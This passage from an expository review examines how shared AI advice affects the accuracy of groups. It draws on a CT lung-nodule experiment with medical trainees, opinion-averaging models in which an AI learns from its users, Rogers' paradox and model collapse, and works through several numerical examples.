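*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured group accuracy more directly. At a hospital in China, 336 medical trainees learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans, then all judged the same 30 scans. Some had help from an AI system during a training workshop, some while judging the scans, some both times and some not at all. The system marked the nodule and estimated the probability of cancer, and it was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%). Trainees who had its help while judging the scans saw its advice from the start, so again they did not record an independent answer first.

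The trainees worked alone. Afterwards, the researchers formed every possible group of three within each condition and calculated how often each group's majority would have been right. They compared the result with the accuracy expected if the three members' errors had been independent.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Vote of three | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
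| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| On the scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Seeing the same advice raised the accuracy of the group's vote by more than it raised individual accuracy, and it narrowed the gap between the vote's accuracy and what independent errors would have given. Without help, the trainees already tended to be wrong about the same scans, and the advice removed more shared mistakes than it introduced. Help given only during training raised accuracy a little but widened the gap from 5.1 to 6.4 points.

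The trainees also followed the system more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who had AI help only on the scans followed it on 77% of the scans it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. For trainees who had help both times, the figures were 84% and 34%. This selectivity allowed the vote of the group with help both times to beat the system by 88.8% to 83.3%, a difference of fewer than two scans out of 30. The group with help only on the scans was about as accurate as the system.

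The experiment cannot show how well the groups would have done by pooling their own unaided judgements with the system's. If everyone's errors are independent and each judgement is given its log-odds weight, the system's answer would stand unless all three trainees disagreed with it. This gives a rough accuracy estimate of about 86% for trainees without AI training and 87% for those with it. Compared with pooling, showing the advice would then have lowered accuracy by about three points for trainees without AI training and raised it by about two for those with it.

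The kind of mistake also changed, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Trainees with no help detected about 79% of the cancers, while those with help only on the scans detected about 71% but offset the extra misses by raising fewer false alarms. In a hospital, a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm, so higher accuracy could still mean worse decisions.

In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, one group had the system's help on only the first 15 of 30 scans. He and colleagues found that on the remaining 15, this group did better than trainees who had never had help, and its members were less often wrong about the same scans as one another. The benefit therefore outlasted the advice, at least within a single session.

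### Who relies on the advice

If some users follow a shared system and others don't, group accuracy depends on which ones follow. Suppose fifteen users vote. Ten of them are right 70% of the time, the other five are right 55% of the time, and the system is right 85% of the time.

| Who follows the system | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 88.9% |
| The five weaker users | 90.6% |
| Five of the stronger users | 87.5% |
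| Everyone | 85.0% |

The weaker users each gain 30 points by following the shared system, twice as much as the stronger ones, and the group loses less information when weaker users follow it than when stronger users do. If the users with the most to gain were also the most likely to defer, the system could help both individuals and the group.

Research doesn't show that people defer to AI neatly according to their skill. *AI-Augmented Predictions* cites studies of consultants, call-centre agents, programmers and others in which AI helped weaker workers most. Among its own forecasters, the more and less skilled halves gained about equally, although skill was measured only with a few short questions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems, notes that people also tend to give advice too little weight.

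The medical trainees who had received AI training were slightly more accurate on their own than those who had not, and they also gained more from AI help on the scans. Their accuracy rose by 10.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the other group. They relied on the system more, but almost all of the extra reliance was on scans where the system was right. Part of this may reflect familiarity with the system's output, since the training used the same annotations.

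He and colleagues go further and conclude that training helped people judge when to override the system. The usual cutoff counts a nodule as malignant if the system puts the probability above 50%. With that cutoff, the two groups overrode wrong advice about equally often (67% and 66%). The trained group did so more often only when the researchers raised the cutoff to 95%. That change increased the number of scans the system was counted as getting wrong from five to 13 out of 30, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to its clear mistakes.

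Confidence may matter as much as skill, because people decide whether to defer by how sure they feel. The average gap between the trainees' confidence and their accuracy was 13.6 points with no help, 7.6 with help on the scans and 6.2 with help both times. But the trainees rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the ratings can't show whether the least confident trainees were the ones who followed it, or whether they were right to. Finding out would take an experiment in which people record an answer and their confidence, see the system's advice, and answer again. Researchers could then take a vote of the first answers, both with and without the system's vote, and compare the results with a vote of the second answers.

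## A shared AI system that learns from people who rely on it

An AI system may later learn from what its users write, some of which repeats advice it gave them. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, note that AI-generated text is already common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, so future models will learn from a mixture of human and AI writing. How reliable such a system becomes depends partly on how much its users defer to it.

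Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to DeGroot's model of opinion averaging. Each person starts with one private signal about an unknown number, and nobody receives any evidence after that. In every round, the system updates its output a and each person i updates a belief pᵢ:

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)[α₁p₁(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)]

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ)[Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t)] + βᵢa(t)

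The training weights α sum to 1 and measure how strongly each person's beliefs count in the system's training data. Someone who writes a lot online would have a high weight. The system keeps a share ρ of its old output, so a low ρ means fast updating. Person i's reliance on the system is βᵢ, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j's belief when they talk. The system's first output is the weighted average of the original signals. People talk to each other once before they can consult it.

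If the network connects everyone, at least one person relies on the system and nobody relies on it completely, everyone's beliefs and the system's output settle on the same number. Acemoglu and colleagues judge that number by its distance from the plain average of the original signals, which is the right standard because they assume that all the signals are equally informative. Their results therefore show how a system shifts influence between people, but not what happens when some people are more reliable than others.

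### When only one person relies on the system

The following calculation is not in their paper. It applies their equations to two people of unequal reliability. Each keeps a weight of 0.8 on their own belief and gives 0.2 to the other's. The system weights them equally and updates at ρ = 0.5. The first person relies on it at 0.5 and the second does not use it. After the first conversation, each round then works like this:

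new a = 0.5a + 0.25p₁ + 0.25p₂

new p₁ = 0.5a + 0.4p₁ + 0.1p₂

new p₂ = 0.2p₁ + 0.8p₂

Multiplying the three equations by 4, 4 and 7 and adding them gives 4a + 4p₁ + 7p₂ on the right-hand side, so this sum has the same value in every round. All three quantities end up equal, which means that the final belief is the sum divided by 15. If the original signals are x and y, the system starts at 0.5x + 0.5y, and the first conversation leaves the two people at 0.8x + 0.2y and 0.2x + 0.8y. The final belief is therefore

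[4(0.5x + 0.5y) + 4(0.8x + 0.2y) + 7(0.2x + 0.8y)] / 15 = 0.44x + 0.56y.

With signals of 10 and 20, they would settle at 15.6 instead of 15. The user loses influence because consulting the system cuts the weight they keep on their own current belief from 0.8 to 0.4, and that belief makes up only part of the system's output.

Suppose the two signals have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4. If neither person relies on the system, or both do equally, each signal gets half the weight and the consensus has an error variance of 1.25. If only the reliable person relies on the system, the error variance is 0.44² × 1 + 0.56² × 4 ≈ 1.45. If only the unreliable person does, it is 0.56² × 1 + 0.44² × 4 ≈ 1.09. The table also includes two systems that each learn from only one person.

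| Who relies on the system | System learns equally from both | Only from the reliable person | Only from the unreliable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.25 | 0.82 | 2.96 |
| Only the reliable person | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.15 |
| Only the unreliable person | 1.09 | 0.83 | 2.37 |

When training gives each person equal weight, the accuracy of the consensus depends on who defers, but even the best arrangement is less accurate than the reliable person alone, whose error variance is 1. If the system learns only from the reliable person, the consensus is more accurate than that person regardless of who uses the system, and its error variance is close to the lowest possible value of 0.80. A developer who knew which person was reliable would improve accuracy more by changing whom the system learns from than by changing who uses it.

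### Fast and slow updating

Acemoglu and colleagues' main result concerns a developer who doesn't know who relies on the system. They divide the population into a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly among themselves. Without the system, the majority has more influence on the consensus than its numbers justify. They then ask whether any single choice of training weights would bring the consensus closer to the plain average at every level of reliance and segregation within a wide range.

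A range of training weights works if updating is slower than a certain speed, but essentially none works if it is faster. The proof assumes that, at the highest possible level of segregation, two people from the same group are more than 20π times as likely to be linked as two people from different groups. Here π is the size of the majority divided by that of the minority.

A system can count as "fast" even if it changes very slowly. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and links within a group are between 5 and 50 times as likely as links across groups, the formulas in the proof give a threshold of ρ ≈ 0.984. To be safe in every case, the system could take no more than about 1.6% of each new output from people's current beliefs.

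The reason is the same as in the two-person example. If only the minority relies on the system, the majority gains influence, so the majority's training weight would have to be low to compensate, whereas it would have to be high if only the majority relied on the system. No weight suits both cases unless the feedback is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a developer who knows how segregated the groups are and who relies on the system can always find training weights that help, at any updating speed. Fast updating is therefore a problem only when the developer lacks that knowledge.

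The choice of training weights can also make the consensus worse when both groups rely on the system equally. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse than it would be with no system, and the consensus moves further from the plain average as segregation rises. Giving the minority more than half of the weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, at least when people rely on the system lightly.

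Slow updating works in this model largely because of how the system starts. Its first output combines people's original signals before they influence one another, and a slow system preserves that combination. In the two-person example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the user's share from 0.44 to 0.47. The same change in ρ reduces the error variance from 1.45 to 1.34 when only the reliable person uses the system, but raises it from 1.09 to 1.17 when only the unreliable one does. A real system that first learned from people after they had argued online for years would have less independent information to preserve. The unknown number in the model also never changes, so a slow system never goes out of date.

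### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues next consider two topics, where each group has evidence about only one. A local system learns about a topic only from the informed group, and that group relies on the system more than the other group does. They prove that two such systems, one for each topic, improve the consensus on both topics compared with no system. Replacing them with one global system, which uses the same training weights for both topics, makes the consensus worse on at least one.

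The proof of the second result is short. Suppose the informed group's average signal is 1 on each topic and uninformed people start at 0. Under the global system, the first group has the same share of the influence, s, on both topics. The consensus is s on the first topic and 1 − s on the second, so the two errors add up to 1. With local systems, they always add up to less. For example, suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and links are five times as likely within a group as between groups. Let ρ be 0.5, and let reliance on each local system be 0.5 in the informed group and 0.1 in the other. The errors then fall from 0.24 and 0.76 without a system to 0.08 and 0.34.

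The result supports weighting sources by topic, which one company could do within one model, so it is a weaker case for local systems than it sounds. A single large model that drew mainly on the informed group for each topic would count as two local systems in this setup. Uninformed people in the setup also treat their ignorance as a belief that the answer is zero, and pass that belief on to others.

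### Rogers' paradox

In the averaging model, people get their evidence without effort. Finding something out usually takes effort, and people may not bother when they can get an easy answer. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described how this can cancel the benefit of copying, a result now called Rogers' paradox. Copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning for oneself. As copiers replace learners, fewer people notice when the world changes, and the copied information goes out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than learners, and by then the population is no better off than if everyone had learned alone.

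*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) presents the simplest AI version. Anyone who finds out a fact for themselves is right but bears a cost c, so their payoff is 1 − c. Asking an AI system that learns from what people write is free, and the payoff is the system's accuracy. If c is 0.3, asking is better as long as the system is right more than 70% of the time, so people keep switching to it. As they switch, they supply fewer new facts for the system to learn from, and its accuracy falls until it reaches 70%. The average payoff is then 0.70, the same as before the system existed.

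The population has become less accurate. Suppose that 5% of facts change between one version of the system and the next, and that people write all of its training text. Le's formula implies that about 12% of people still find things out for themselves. They are always right and the other 88% are right 70% of the time, so the average person is right about 74% of the time, compared with 100% when everyone learned alone. The benefit of the effort people save exactly offsets the harm from their extra mistakes.

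*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates a population of 1,000 people in which the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who learn for themselves find it 62.7% of the time, a figure that already includes a penalty for learning. The others copy a random person or an AI system, and the system is right as often as the population was one step earlier. People with the right behaviour are more likely to survive (93% against 85%), and newcomers usually inherit a survivor's way of learning. In the long run, about 58% of the population has the right behaviour, with or without the AI system. This did not change when copying the system carried a smaller penalty or was more dependable than copying another person.

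The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. When Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, with the system writing 30% of its own training text, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without the system to 0.84 with it. People with low costs kept learning and were no worse off, while those with high costs gained by deferring to the system. But the system became less accurate as it wrote more of its own training text. Its accuracy was 84% when people wrote all the text and 76% when the system wrote 60% of it.

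### Ways out of the paradox

Collins and colleagues first simulated withholding the AI system whenever people would do better on their own. People relied on it much less, but the population did no better in the long run. Letting people check the system's answer and learn for themselves if it was wrong improved the long-run result, though less so in a fast-changing world. Someone with a 58% chance of getting the right behaviour from the system and a 62.7% chance of finding it alone would succeed 84% of the time by trying both. The simulation assumes that people can always tell whether an answer worked.

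In Le's model, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than c(1 − c), where c is the cost of finding out. This limit is 0.21 when c is 0.3. If checking costs 0.05 and everyone can do it, the average payoff settles at about 0.93 instead of 0.70. People who check also write down correct facts, which improves the system for those who only ask.

The best update frequency here differs from that in the averaging model. Collins and colleagues found that updating more often made little difference beyond a certain point, but updating too rarely left the population worse informed, especially when the world changed quickly. Slow updating protects people's original evidence, which helps only while that evidence is still true.

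A system that can investigate the world itself, for instance by running code or searching the web, does not depend entirely on its users for information. In the simulations, this ability helped substantially if the system needed few resources to learn and was usually right. If it was often wrong, it left the population worse informed unless people checked its answers.

Collins and colleagues also modelled a loss of skill, in which each use of the system cuts a person's chance of learning alone by a tenth. After ten uses, 35% of the original chance is left. The population ended up worse informed than when people checked the system's answers without losing skill. Its knowledge recovered when people could also copy each other, even with a larger penalty for doing so, because they gradually relied less on the system that was reducing their skill.

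The largest improvement came from directing each learner to a suitable source. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor et al., 2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems, one learning from the copiers, one from the independent learners and one from the whole population. People also differed in their ability to learn alone. In the long run, 57.8% of people had the right behaviour when they picked sources at random, compared with 92.6% when a central program chose for each of them. That is almost the maximum, since the original simulation's formula would give 93% if everyone learned successfully.

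The program tracked the expected performance of every person and every way of learning, which no real institution could do for a whole society. Still, it was limited in that people could copy only their ten nearest neighbours and one of the AI systems was always unavailable. Bhatt and colleagues point out that routing is useful only if the sources differ in performance or cost. If all the AI systems make similar mistakes, choosing between them achieves little.

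### Evidence from real use

No experiment has yet followed real people who rely on an AI system while the system learns from them, though some studies have tested parts of this feedback loop. Acemoglu and colleagues present only theory and call for experiments that vary the training weights. Collins and colleagues describe their simulations as highly simplified, and Le has not tested the model of askers and learners with real users.

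Le tested the part that involves no people by training a series of small language models, each on text that came 30% from a correct source and 70% from the previous model. The text said where 2,000 fictional people lived. When nobody moved house, the later models gave the correct address for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained only on the correct source. When 40% of the people moved between one model and the next, accuracy fell to 12%, and the models gave an old address for another 8% of people. Models that started from their predecessor's weights were more accurate (65% when nobody moved and 28% when 40% did), but they gave old addresses for 21% of people when people moved. The experiment confirms that copied facts go out of date, but Le fixed the share of fresh text in advance, whereas in Rogers' paradox it shrinks because people stop looking things up.

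Bhatt and colleagues tested routing with real people, but the helpers did not learn from them. Participants answered mathematics questions at three levels and could hand a question to the language model Llama-3-70B or to a simulated helper with the accuracy of an average person. They had to accept the helper's answer. People without helpers scored about 60%, those who chose helpers freely scored 58%, and those who received advice on whom to choose scored about 61%. The score rose to 65.2% when a mistake also forced people to hand over their next question at that level. Always using the better source at each level would have given about 62% on average, so some of this gain must have come from something else, such as people taking more care or the program adapting to each person's strengths.

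There is less evidence about whether people stop finding things out. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Burtch, Lee and Chen reporting that generative AI has degraded online communities where people shared what they had learned. But the medical trainees in He and colleagues' study judged scans slightly better on their own after working with an AI system, so using one does not always erode skill. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a related model and stresses that shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their own efforts sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Researchers could measure this by giving some groups a system that learns from their answers and others a system that doesn't, then comparing how often people in each group still look for the answer themselves.
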